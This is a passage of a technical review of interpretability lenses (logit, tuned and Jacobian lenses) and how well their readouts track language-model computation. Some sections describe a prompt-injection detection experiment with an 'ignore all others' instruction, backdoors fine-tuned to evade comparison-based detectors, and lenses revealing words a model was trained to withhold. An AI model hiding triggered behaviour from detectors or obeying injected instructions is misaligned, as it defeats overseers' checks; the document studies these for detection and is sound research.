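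Razzhigaev and colleagues studied the opposite case, where neighbouring hidden states are very similar, by training small models with a penalty that pulled these states towards the same direction. The updates became less linear, and the larger model's average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They tentatively suggest that the model compensated for the smaller variation with more nonlinear processing. The result shows that layers can do useful processing even when neighbouring hidden states are similar, though it may not hold elsewhere because the models were small and the training text was simple.

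Replacing a layer with its linear approximation is a more direct test. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports an r-squared of 0.93 for a linear approximation of the last layer of Mistral 7B. Replacing that layer with a linear map cut its parameters from 218 million to 6.3 million and raised perplexity by only 1.71. It is reasonable to infer that this one layer does little beyond a linear map on similar text.

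Linear replacement breaks down when several layers are replaced at once. After five replacements in sequence, the r-squared fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. Errors add up in the residual stream, and each replacement changes the inputs to the layers above it, so those layers are no longer approximately linear on the inputs they receive. *Variance Is Not Importance* therefore describes a layer's linearity as conditional on the layers before it. *ReplaceMe* (2025) instead replaces several consecutive layers with one linear map, fitted to the hidden states before and after them. This needs no further training, but the results depend considerably on the text used for fitting.

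Averages can also hide the cases where the layers matter most. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, Razzhigaev and colleagues found a long tail of tokens with much larger errors than the rest. They suggest that a few tokens with rare features trigger strongly nonlinear processing, which greatly influences the model's behaviour.

An experiment on attention in *Jump to Conclusions* raises a similar concern. Yom Din and colleagues replaced only the attention part of the skipped layers with a linear map from the same position, so that position received no information from the rest of the sentence in those layers. This did less damage than replacing the feed-forward parts or the normalization steps. They speculate that the later layers' attention adds important information only "in more delicate cases", which may be the cases that interest someone using a lens to study reasoning.

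### Stitching

In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, freeze both, and train only a simple map between them. If the combined network does as well as the second network did on its own, they often conclude that the two networks represent similar information. Belrose and colleagues describe the tuned lens as a stitch from an intermediate layer directly onto the unembedding.

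Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that the usual conclusion doesn't follow. Their receiver was an image classifier trained on greyscale handwritten digits, and their sender had learned to classify plain patches of colour, with one colour for each of ten classes. They trained and tested the stitch on the colour patches, which contain no digits. The combined network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on its own task.

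They also replaced the sender with ten clusters of random vectors, one for each class, and stitched those into a digit classifier just as successfully. In further experiments, they stitched a network trained on photographs to one trained to recognize birdsong.

The likely reason is that the receiver already maps certain regions of its input space to "0", others to "1", and so on. Given any ten well-separated clusters, a stitch only has to move each one into the right region, regardless of what the clusters represented in the sender. A lens that turns a hidden state for Switzerland into "Bern" works in the same way.

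*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defends a more favourable reading of stitching. A fixed map can't create information, so if the stitched network predicts the labels well, the sending layer must have contained information about them. The paper counts two representations as functionally similar only if stitching works well in both directions.

The stitch could succeed because the colour determined the label in the data used for it, so the colour network had all the information about the label. It had no information about the shapes of digits, which the receiver normally uses. A successful stitch is therefore evidence that the sending network has information about the output, but not that the two networks compute the output in the same way. Smith and colleagues add that a failed stitch is also inconclusive, since training may have missed a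 good map.

An earlier study, *Model Stitching* (2023), found that later layers of a network stitched well into much earlier ones, although it had expected only nearby layers to be compatible. It took this as evidence that the layers' representations are similar. The experiments with colours and noise make that interpretation harder to believe.

The training objective for the stitch also matters. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares training the map on the final task with training it to reproduce the receiver's internal vectors (direct matching), and finds that direct matching is the better compromise for measuring similarity. The tuned lens corresponds to training on the task, and the regression in *Jump to Conclusions* corresponds to direct matching. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that a stitched model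 trained on the task can exploit cues that neither network had learned to use.

R-squared has one advantage over KL divergence. A middle layer's hidden state contains more than the next-token prediction, so a map that has to reproduce all of it has less freedom to predict the model's final output directly. The advantage is smaller when the target is the last layer, where much of the hidden state concerns the output.

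### The Jacobian lens

Regression finds a matrix by looking at which hidden states occur together. One can instead ask how the final hidden state would *change* if one nudged the intermediate one. The table of these sensitivities, with an entry for every pair of coordinates, is a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. The Jacobian lens averages it over many texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\,W_U$$

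The average runs over prompts, positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, so the lens includes a hidden state's effect on later tokens as well as on the next one. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens to compute the average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the default target was the hidden state just before the last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. The experimenters also tried variants, including one that kept only the effect on the same position and one that held the attention pattern fixed, and the qualitative results stayed the same.

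### An average derivative is not a regression coefficient

Both methods produce a matrix that maps one layer to another, and under idealized conditions the two matrices are the same. The comparison below is a derivation whose assumptions hold only roughly, at best, in real models.

Let $x$ be the hidden state at one position, and let $c$ contain the hidden states of all earlier positions at the same layer. Together they determine the final hidden state at that position, $y = f(x, c)$. The average derivative with respect to $x$ is $J = \mathbb{E}[\partial f/\partial x]$. (This covers only the effect on the same position.) A regression of $y$ on $x$ alone, with centred data, gives

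$$A = \mathrm{Cov}(y, x)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, x)^{-1}$$

Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics, connects the two. If $z = (x, c)$ has a joint Gaussian distribution and $f$ is smooth, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y, z) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right]\mathrm{Cov}(z, z)$$

So a regression on all the positions at once recovers the average derivatives exactly, however nonlinear $f$ is. For a regression on $x$ alone, take only the part of this equation that concerns $x$ and write $K = \mathbb{E}[\partial f/\partial c]$. Then

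$$A = J + K\,\mathrm{Cov}(c, x)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, x)^{-1}$$

The extra term is the influence of the other positions, multiplied by how well $x$ predicts them. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It is zero if the other positions have no influence on average, or if $x$ is uncorrelated with them.

For example, let $x$ and $c$ be single numbers, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. Suppose a later layer copies $c$ into the output and ignores $x$, so that $y = c$. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is zero, and changing $x$ by hand would not change $y$. Yet the regression of $y$ on $x$ has a coefficient of 0.8 and an r-squared of 0.64. A lens built from this regression would show an answer at this position that the model only later copies from another position.

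The tuned lens minimizes KL divergence, not squared error, so the formula doesn't apply to it exactly. But its optimum also depends only on which hidden states occur with which outputs. If two models had identical pairs of hidden state and output, but the hidden state produced the output in only one of them, the best tuned lens would be the same for both, while their Jacobian lenses would generally differ. This helps explain why *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the tuned lens's objective "correlational rather than causal".

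The phrase describes how training chooses the matrix. The tuned lens's directions can still affect the model. When Belrose and colleagues erased the directions that mattered most to their lens, the model's output changed as well.

"Causal" also has a narrow meaning here, since a derivative measures the response to a very small change. Suppose $x$ is always +1 or −1 and a later layer computes $y = \tanh(10x)$, which is almost exactly +1 or −1. The curve is nearly flat at both values, so the average derivative is nearly zero. But switching $x$ from −1 to +1 would flip the output, and the regression coefficient is very close to 1, so regression describes the effect of $x$ better here. (Stein's lemma doesn't apply, because $x$ is far from Gaussian.) Averaging can also hide an effect if a hidden state pushes the output one way in half of its contexts and the other way in the rest.

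The Jacobian lens also multiplies $J_\ell$ by the whole hidden state, not by a small change in it. Its readout is therefore an extrapolation and could be misleading where the later layers respond very differently to large changes than to small ones.

The difference matters in practice for one method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens has no direction for words that span several tokens, so the experimenters built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that ended just before the word would naturally appear. The experimenters averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average over all the other words, and multiplied the result by the inverse covariance matrix. This is essentially a regression, and the paper justifies it with Stein's lemma. If the lemma's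 assumptions held, the template lens would be close to a Jacobian lens.

The paper acknowledges that these assumptions don't hold. Hidden states aren't Gaussian, and the next word depends on more than the hidden state at one position. In early layers, the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. This fits the derivation. But the template lens also differs from the Jacobian lens in its target and in the text it was built from, so the omitted positions may not fully explain the result.

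The Jacobian lens is not optimized to match the model's prediction, and on Sonnet 4.5 it matched poorly. Through most of the network, its KL divergence from the final output was higher than even the logit lens's, but it found known intermediate values better than either of the other lenses.

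## Agreement on new data and fine-tuned models

Every output-agreement score is an average over a sample of text, and researchers often apply the lens to inputs quite unlike that sample. *What do your logits know?*, for example, applies tuned lenses trained on text from the Pile to models answering questions about images, such as whether a picture contains a gray sphere. The lenses' published scores come from other text in the Pile. The lenses may well work on the image questions, but a good score on the Pile is weak evidence that they do.

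### Rare errors in a good average

KL divergence is never negative, so if one kind of context makes up a share $w$ of the test text, the mean KL on that kind can't exceed the overall mean divided by $w$. If the overall mean is 0.2 bits, the limit is 0.4 bits for a kind that makes up half the text. For a kind that makes up a thousandth, the limit is 200 bits, which rules out almost nothing.

The average can even favour the wrong lens. Suppose that one position in a thousand is in the middle of a calculation, and two lenses have these mean KL values, in bits:

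| | Ordinary text | Calculations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens A | 0.20 | 6.0 | 0.206 |
| Lens B | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.210 |

Lens A scores better overall, although lens B is far better on calculations and almost as good on the rest of the text. Lens B would score better overall if calculations made up more than about 0.2% of the text.

People can also create rare differences on purpose. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, gave Qwen3.5-4B several backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. For some versions, they also penalized the model during fine-tuning for differing from the original model on prompts without the trigger. With this penalty, two detection methods that compare the models on ordinary text ranked the backdoor's target words much lower. Two models can therefore agree closely on ordinary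 text but behave differently when the trigger appears, and the same could be true of a lens and the model it reads.

Small errors also add up over a long text. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts is the sum of the average divergences at each token, a fact *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses in comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. If an early-exit system had a KL divergence of 0.01 bits from the full model at every token, the divergence over 5,000-token texts would be 50 bits.

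### New text and changed prompts

Yom Din and colleagues tested their linear shortcut maps on a second source of text. For the 24-layer GPT-2 and BERT, they fitted one set of maps on Wikipedia and another on news sentences, then scored each set on the other source. BERT's Precision@1 barely changed, falling by 0.1% with the news maps on Wikipedia and rising by 1.1% with the Wikipedia maps on news. GPT-2's fell by 5.5% and 8%. (These are changes relative to maps fitted on the same source, averaged over layers.)

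They conclude that the maps capture general features of the model. That conclusion is reasonable for edited English prose, but computer code or another language would be a harder test.

New data can also mean an altered version of a familiar prompt. Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from prompts with yes-or-no questions and measured how much each removal changed a model's log-odds between the two answers. Across pairs of eleven models, the median r-squared was 0.718 for the log-odds but 0.451 for the changes. Models that gave the same answers were often affected by different sentences. On questions that both models answered correctly, however, the r-squared was higher for the changes than for the log-odds, so part of the 0.718 probably reflects simple agreement on yes or no.

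Belrose and colleagues ran a comparable test on lenses in Pythia 160M. They took the ten directions that most affected a lens's readout, replaced the hidden state's values along those directions with values from another text, and compared the resulting changes in the readout and the model's output. The two changes were more similar in direction at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. This is evidence that a tuned lens can still agree with the output after the hidden state is changed, at least in one small model.

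### Using a lens on another layer

For their transfer tests on Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues defined a transfer penalty:

$$\text{penalty}(\ell \to \ell') = \mathcal{C}(\text{lens}_\ell, h_{\ell'}) - \mathcal{C}(\text{lens}_\ell, h_\ell)$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the cross-entropy of a lens on a given layer's hidden states. Besides being low between nearby layers, the penalties were lower where the two layers' hidden states had similar covariance matrices, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity. Penalties were higher for lenses trained on layers with the two high-variance coordinates and tested on layers without them than for the reverse.

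A low penalty from an earlier layer to a later one tends to overstate how well the lens transfers, because the later layer usually holds more usable information. Suppose the layer-10 lens has a cross-entropy of 4 bits on both layer 10 and layer 20, but a lens trained for layer 20 would reach 3 bits. The penalty is zero, even though the transferred lens misses one bit of available information.

Given the correlation with covariance, a researcher could compare the covariance of hidden states on new text with that on the training text before trusting a lens there. A large difference would be a warning, but a close match wouldn't show that the lens is reliable. For example, reflecting every hidden state through the average leaves the covariance unchanged but could completely change the readouts.

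A lens can also fail when its target is too far from the hidden state it reads. A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that a Jacobian lens aimed at the final hidden state of one such model, Ouro, returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. The paper attributes this to the average derivative vanishing between loops, not to a lack of information in the hidden states. It proposes aiming each lens at a nearer target that the hidden state can still influence.

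### Using a base model's lens on a fine-tuned model

Vicuna 13B is a 2023 chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues trained one tuned lens on each model, using text from RedPajama, a public dataset modeled on LLaMA's training data. To transfer the LLaMA lens to Vicuna, they kept the lens's affine maps and combined them with Vicuna's own unembedding.

On RedPajama, the transferred lens's KL to Vicuna's final output was at worst 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the lens trained on Vicuna. On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The transferred lens also did much better than the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* concludes that fine-tuning has a minimal effect on the representations the tuned lens uses.

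The worst case, 0.3 bits per byte, is larger than "minimal" suggests. English tokens average roughly four bytes, so it amounts to more than a bit per token. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports a median KL of 0.40 bits per byte over 66 pairs of a fine-tuned model and its base, against 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type. At worst, then, transferring the lens added an error about as large as the typical effect of fine-tuning on a model's output. The result on conversations is more reassuring for practical use, although neither lens had been trained on conversations, so the Vicuna lens had less of an advantage there.

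Transfer looks less reliable in a recent test on models with more post-training. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) applied a Jacobian lens fitted on the base Olmo-3-7B model to three successive checkpoints. The first had been trained on example answers, the second also on preferences between answers, and the third also by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

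The test used 30 written steps of addition, such as "9 + 1 (carry-over) = 10". Dalton read the hidden state at layer 23 just before the carried digit and again just before the result, and recorded the rank that the lens gave to the number that came next. He decoded each state twice, with the checkpoint's own final normalization and unembedding and with the base model's. These are the median ranks:

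| Checkpoint | Before the carry, own unembedding | Before the carry, base unembedding | Before the result, own unembedding | Before the result, base unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Preferences | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Combining the base model's map with the checkpoint's own unembedding is the method Belrose and colleagues used for Vicuna. Here it worked almost perfectly before the result but failed before the carry, a few tokens earlier. Failures at positions like these would barely change an average over ordinary text.

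The low ranks with the base unembedding suggest that the hidden states still held the carry in a form close to the base model's. But Dalton did not refit the lens on the later checkpoints, so it is unclear whether refitting would have repaired the readouts. He also chose the 30 cases because the steps strongly influenced the model's later predictions, so the failure may be less common in other cases.

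Other researchers already rely on this kind of transfer. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fits one Jacobian lens on the original Qwen3-8B, using 24 short texts, and uses it to read every model in the study. The paper counts how many of the lens's top ten tokens are words like "false" or "mistaken". Dalton's figures are a good reason to check such a lens at the positions of interest before using it.

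### Early readouts that beat the final output

So far, any disagreement with the output has counted as an error in the lens. Sometimes the disagreement is the useful part.

In 2023, Danny Halawi, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt gave language models prompts containing several worked examples with wrong answers. Logit-lens predictions from earlier layers were often more accurate than the final output, because the final output tended to follow the bad examples. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, on which the logit lens works poorly. On SICK, a task about the logical relation between two sentences, accuracy in all three models peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 at an early layer, then fell to chance (one in three) by the last layer.

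The early advantage is modest, but it would lower the lens's agreement score. The advantage also shows that a tuned lens doesn't reproduce the final output on every input, even though it was trained only to match that output.

The result doesn't show that the early layers worked out the right answer and the later layers overrode it. The wrong labels may not yet have reached the final position at those depths. The lens may also have contributed to the answer, since it learned from ordinary text what the model usually ends up predicting from such hidden states.

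BLOOM and GPT-Neo date from 2022 and 2021, but *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports a similar effect. On most of its datasets, models that stopped early did better than the full model when the context was harmful. At some confidence thresholds, stopping early did not significantly reduce accuracy when the context was helpful. The paper attributes the improvement on harmful contexts to the model not fully processing the misleading context. This explanation is at least as consistent with the wrong labels arriving late as with the model overriding a right answer.

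*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to locate where a model suppresses the correct answer when it counts characters in a word. It reads the hidden state before the attention part of each layer and again before the feed-forward part, which narrows the location to one part. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) and *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) both report that logit-lens readouts can also reveal a word that a model has learned to withhold. Because the model keeps that word out of its output, a lens that matched the output perfectly at those layers would miss it.

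### Detecting injected prompts

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the way the lens's readouts changed across layers could reveal a prompt injection attack. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore all others and print a particular wrong answer. At each layer, they recorded the log probability that the lens gave to each possible answer. They fitted two standard outlier detectors to these values from normal prompts, then used them to score a mixture of normal and injected prompts.

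The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random injected prompt a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The baseline used no lens and measured how far a middle-layer hidden state was from those of normal prompts. For each lens, the table gives the better of the two detectors:

| Task | Accuracy, normal → injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance baseline |
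|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| MC TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
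| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens was nearly perfect on five tasks and usually did better than the logit lens, though it did worse on SciQ. Its better output agreement may have helped. The distance baseline did at least as well as the tuned lens on eight of the nine tasks, so detecting this attack seldom required reading the hidden states as predictions. The exception was ARC-Challenge, where the logit lens did almost as well as the tuned lens.

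Every attack used the same wording except for the wrong answer, and the normal prompts had no added sentence. The detectors may therefore have reacted to the unusual ending rather than to the attack itself. Adding a harmless instruction to the normal prompts would test this. Pythia is also a 2023 base model that was not trained to follow instructions or resist injected ones, so the results may not carry over to current assistants.

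### Reasoning models

Output agreement concerns the next token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses the logit lens at each step of the written reasoning to judge whether the model has already committed to the correct answer.

The experimenters checked the lens against Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model continue. Over 8,864 steps from three models, the two methods agreed 75.6% of the time at middle layers. When they disagreed, Patchscopes had almost always found the correct answer and the lens had missed it. The experimenters concluded that the lens is conservative.

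That may be right, but the same two figures would result if the lens never found the answer and Patchscopes found it in 24.4% of steps. On logic problems with clear intermediate steps, the lens-based measure of commitment scored 0.914 for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the lens finds answers at least in that setting.

A model may not keep a correct answer that is available partway through its reasoning. Dalton gave the Olmo checkpoints partial reasoning traces for addition problems and asked for the answer at regular points. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of the traces in any group had reached a point after which the answer stayed correct. By the end, the share was between 40.0% and 84.4%. The checkpoints could often give the right answer straight from the prompt, but were less able to do so partway through the reasoning.

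## Information a model computes but does not output next

A model that reaches an answer in several steps can compute intermediate values that never appear in its next-token prediction. Output agreement compares a readout only with that prediction, so a lens can score well even if its readouts omit those values.

### Four properties of a piece of information

Take a piece of information such as "the planet is Mars". At a given layer, it can have any of four properties:

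- It is *present* if some decoder, however complex, could recover it from the hidden state.
- It is *simply decodable* if an affine map could recover it.
- It is *ranked high* if a token that names it is near the top of a lens's readout.
- It is *used* if changing it in the hidden state would change what the rest of the model computes.

None of these guarantees the next. Information can be present but not simple to decode, as with the two coordinates whose signs a decoder had to compare. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) mentions a real example, a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It solves its prediction task perfectly, so it must hold the information the task requires, but it does not hold that information in a linear form.

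A simple probe can also decode information that does not rank high. In *What do your logits know?*, each picture showed three to ten simple objects, and the model had to say whether a particular object was there. A linear probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states estimated the number of other objects, which the questions never asked about, with an average error of 0.60, against a baseline of 2.00. A probe given only the model's two highest logits, which were for "Yes" and "No", had an average error of 1.78.

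A high rank doesn't guarantee use either. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave large open-weights models questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon, with a row of dots between the question and the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the logit lens showed both atomic numbers at the dots, and then their sum. When it answered wrongly, the two numbers were still readable but the sum was missing. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieved the numbers but failed to add them. This is likely, although later layers could have used the numbers in some other way.

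The model can also use information that never ranks high. The clearest example involves directions that the unembedding ignores, described below.

### The argument from discarded distinctions

The main reason to doubt output agreement as a guide to intermediate values is a short argument:

1. Two contexts can have the same final output even though the model computed different things on the way.
2. An output-agreement score compares the readout only with the final output.
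3. A lens therefore gains nothing by giving different readouts in those two contexts, and the best-scoring lens may give the same one.

For example, suppose a model outputs "red" with probability 1 after both "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" and "the color of a ripe tomato is". For the first prompt, it probably has to identify Mars as an intermediate step. A lens that matches the output perfectly also returns "red" with probability 1 for both prompts, so its readouts don't show that only the first involved a planet.

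When the output is certain, the KL divergence is simply $-\log_2 q(\text{red})$. Three possible readouts for the planet prompt score as follows:

| Readout | KL to the final output (bits) |
|---|---|
| red 1 | 0 |
| red 0.999, Mars 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| Mars 0.6, red 0.3, other tokens 0.1 | 1.74 |

The readout with Mars at the top would be the most informative about the computation, but it has by far the worst score. A readout with Mars in second place has almost no loss, but replacing Mars with any other wrong token, such as "Jupiter" or "the", would leave the loss unchanged, because the formula uses only the probability of "red".

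The first step of the argument is only approximately true of real outputs. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that different prompts almost never give the same final vector, and the unembedding turns that vector into tens of thousands of logits, which preserve most of its information. *What do your logits know?* measured how much information about the rest of a picture remains in the logits behind a one-word answer. The error in estimating the number of other objects fell from 1.78 with the two highest logits to 1.27 with roughly 70, and to 0.84 with more than 500.

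These traces barely affect the KL divergence, however. Suppose that both prompts give "red" a probability of 0.999, and the remaining 0.001 goes to "Mars" after the planet prompt and "tomato" after the other. A lens that gives the average of the two outputs in both cases loses the distinction between them, but its KL divergence is only 0.001 bits. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the lens to preserve the distinction, particularly if the lens still has much larger errors elsewhere.

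The same study also has some evidence against a strong version of the argument. The experimenters trained a linear probe on the tuned lens's logits for "Yes" and "No" at every layer, again about 70 numbers. Its average error for the number of other objects was 1.13, slightly lower than with the same number of final logits. So the tuned lens doesn't erase everything irrelevant to the answer. But a person who reads the lens's top tokens would see only "Yes" and "No", and 70 random projections of the hidden states might have preserved as much.

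The best lens might still assign Mars some probability, because it applies one affine map to every context, and hidden states that represent Mars also occur just before the word "Mars". The best readout is an average over the contexts that the lens can't distinguish. If "Mars" comes next in a fifth of them, the lens should give it 20% after the color prompt too. The argument shows only that the best-scoring lens may drop an intermediate value. Whether it does depends on how often the value is the next token and how well the lens can distinguish those cases from others.

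### Values consumed on the way to an answer

Mars is a value that the model needs for its answer but doesn't output. The dots in Brauer and colleagues' prompts give a more extreme example. The token after a dot is usually another dot, and the prompts began with five worked examples that had the same filler, so the model could presumably predict the next dot with near certainty. A lens that agreed perfectly with the model's output at those positions would show dots.

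Yet the model was doing something useful there. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. On sums of two facts, the logit lens picked up the first number at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. (For this analysis, Brauer and colleagues looked only at numeric tokens, so other tokens may have ranked above the numbers.)

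To test whether the model used these values, they ran pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died. They then copied what the attention mechanism stores at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots and 500 pairs, the answer to the first question moved from 96th to 11th place in the second run's output, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. In the two-fact task, copying only the dots where the lens had found one of the two numbers preserved most of the effect, while copying only the other dots had almost no effect.

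This is good evidence that the model computed and used values without including them in its next-token prediction. Full swaps were a minority, perhaps because the answer position could still attend directly to the original question.

### Content needed only for later tokens

A model also has reasons to keep information that has no effect on the next token but will matter afterwards. Shai and colleagues use a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, over and over. Consider an observer who joins partway through the sequence:

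- After seeing "01", the observer knows that a random bit comes next, and then a 0.
- After seeing "10", the observer can't tell which of the two was the random bit. The next token is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is a 0 with a probability of only 1/4.

The best next-token prediction is the same in both cases, so a lens that matched it perfectly would give the same readout for both, even though the two observers should expect different tokens after that. An observer's probabilities for the possible positions in the cycle are called a belief state, and here two different belief states lead to the same next-token prediction.

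Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process that produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's hidden states to the correct belief states. They then compared distances between the fitted points with distances between the true belief states, which gave an r-squared of 0.95, and with distances between next-token probabilities, which gave only 0.31, so the transformer had kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next token.

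But the linear map needed the hidden states from all layers at once, and the last layer represented the belief states poorly. A lens reads one layer at a time, so it could miss this information even with a better target. Shai and colleagues also say they tested only whether the belief states are represented, and did not look for the mechanism that updates them.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for information about later tokens in the hidden states of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model outputs "New" and then "York". They asked whether the single hidden state at "in" already contains "York".

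Their best method placed the hidden state at the end of a short trained prompt and let the model continue. On 1,000 test tokens, it predicted the token *after* next with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of token pairs. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer. Choosing the layer with the best next-token agreement would therefore not select the layers that best predict the token after next.

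Not all of the 48% comes from the hidden state, because the method also gives the model the correct next token. A model can often complete "New" with "York" from the token alone, which is presumably why Pal and colleagues compared the method with token pairs. Linear maps from the hidden state did much worse. At layer 14, on contexts that ended in a token of four or more characters, a linear map was right 24.4% of the time and the trained prompt 52.1%. But the linear maps did not receive the next token, so part of that gap may not reflect how the hidden state stores the information.

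The Jacobian lens is designed to include effects on later tokens, so it can show some of this content. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, but it simply counted. At intermediate layers, the lens's top tokens included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output, along with words like "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the final few layers, the readout switched to the next token. A record of progress could well help determine when the model stops counting, but we can't confirm this from the readout alone.

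### Candidates raised and then suppressed

Some intermediate layers favor a token that later layers reject. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) found that this happens systematically in the Llama-2 models. The correct next token in each of their prompts was a Chinese word whose English equivalent is also a single token. One prompt required the model to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese.

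In the first half of the layers, the logit lens gave almost no probability to either the Chinese or the English word. The probability of "flower" and other English equivalents rose sharply around the middle of the model, then declined. The probability of the Chinese words grew slowly and overtook that of the English words only in the last five layers or so. The pattern held for translation and fill-in-the-blank prompts in all three model sizes. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese token rose alongside that of the English one.

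It is still unclear how much this depends on the model. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports English equivalents in the logit lens for several newer models, such as "vegetables" before the model outputs the Dutch "groenten". They appeared least in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the models, and most in Gemma-2-27b, the least multilingual.

"Flower" may be a consumed value, like Mars, rather than a suppressed candidate. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work with abstract concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. On that view, "flower" was never a candidate for the output, only the token nearest to a concept that later layers turn into Chinese.

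The loss has the same effect in both cases. If the final output gives the English word almost no probability, the loss penalizes a lens for showing it. If the later layers suppress a candidate only partly, so that it ends with a probability of 10%, a lens needs to give it about 10% to match. Output agreement is therefore a problem mainly for candidates whose final probability is close to zero. These can be the most interesting candidates, such as words that a model has learned not to output.

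### Directions the unembedding ignores

A hidden state can also contain information that doesn't correspond to any token. The unembedding in GPT-2 Small converts a hidden state of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that about a dozen directions in the hidden state have almost no effect on the logits, and they call these an effective null space.

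Certain neurons in the last layer write almost exclusively to these directions. They have unusually large output weights, which training penalizes, so they probably do something important. Stolfo and colleagues call them entropy neurons, a name from earlier work, and they act through the final normalization:

1. The neuron adds a large vector in directions that the unembedding ignores.
2. The hidden state becomes longer.
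3. The normalization step rescales the whole vector to a standard size, which shrinks the part that the unembedding does read.
4. All the logits move closer together, so the model becomes less confident, but their order stays almost the same.

If two tokens have logits 4 apart, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 98%. Doubling the length of the hidden state in this way halves the gap to 2, which lowers the probability to 88% but doesn't change the ranking.

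Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing each neuron at its average value and measuring the change in the model's loss over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the test with the normalization scale held constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for the six entropy neurons, and nearly all of it for some of them. Similar neurons exist in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

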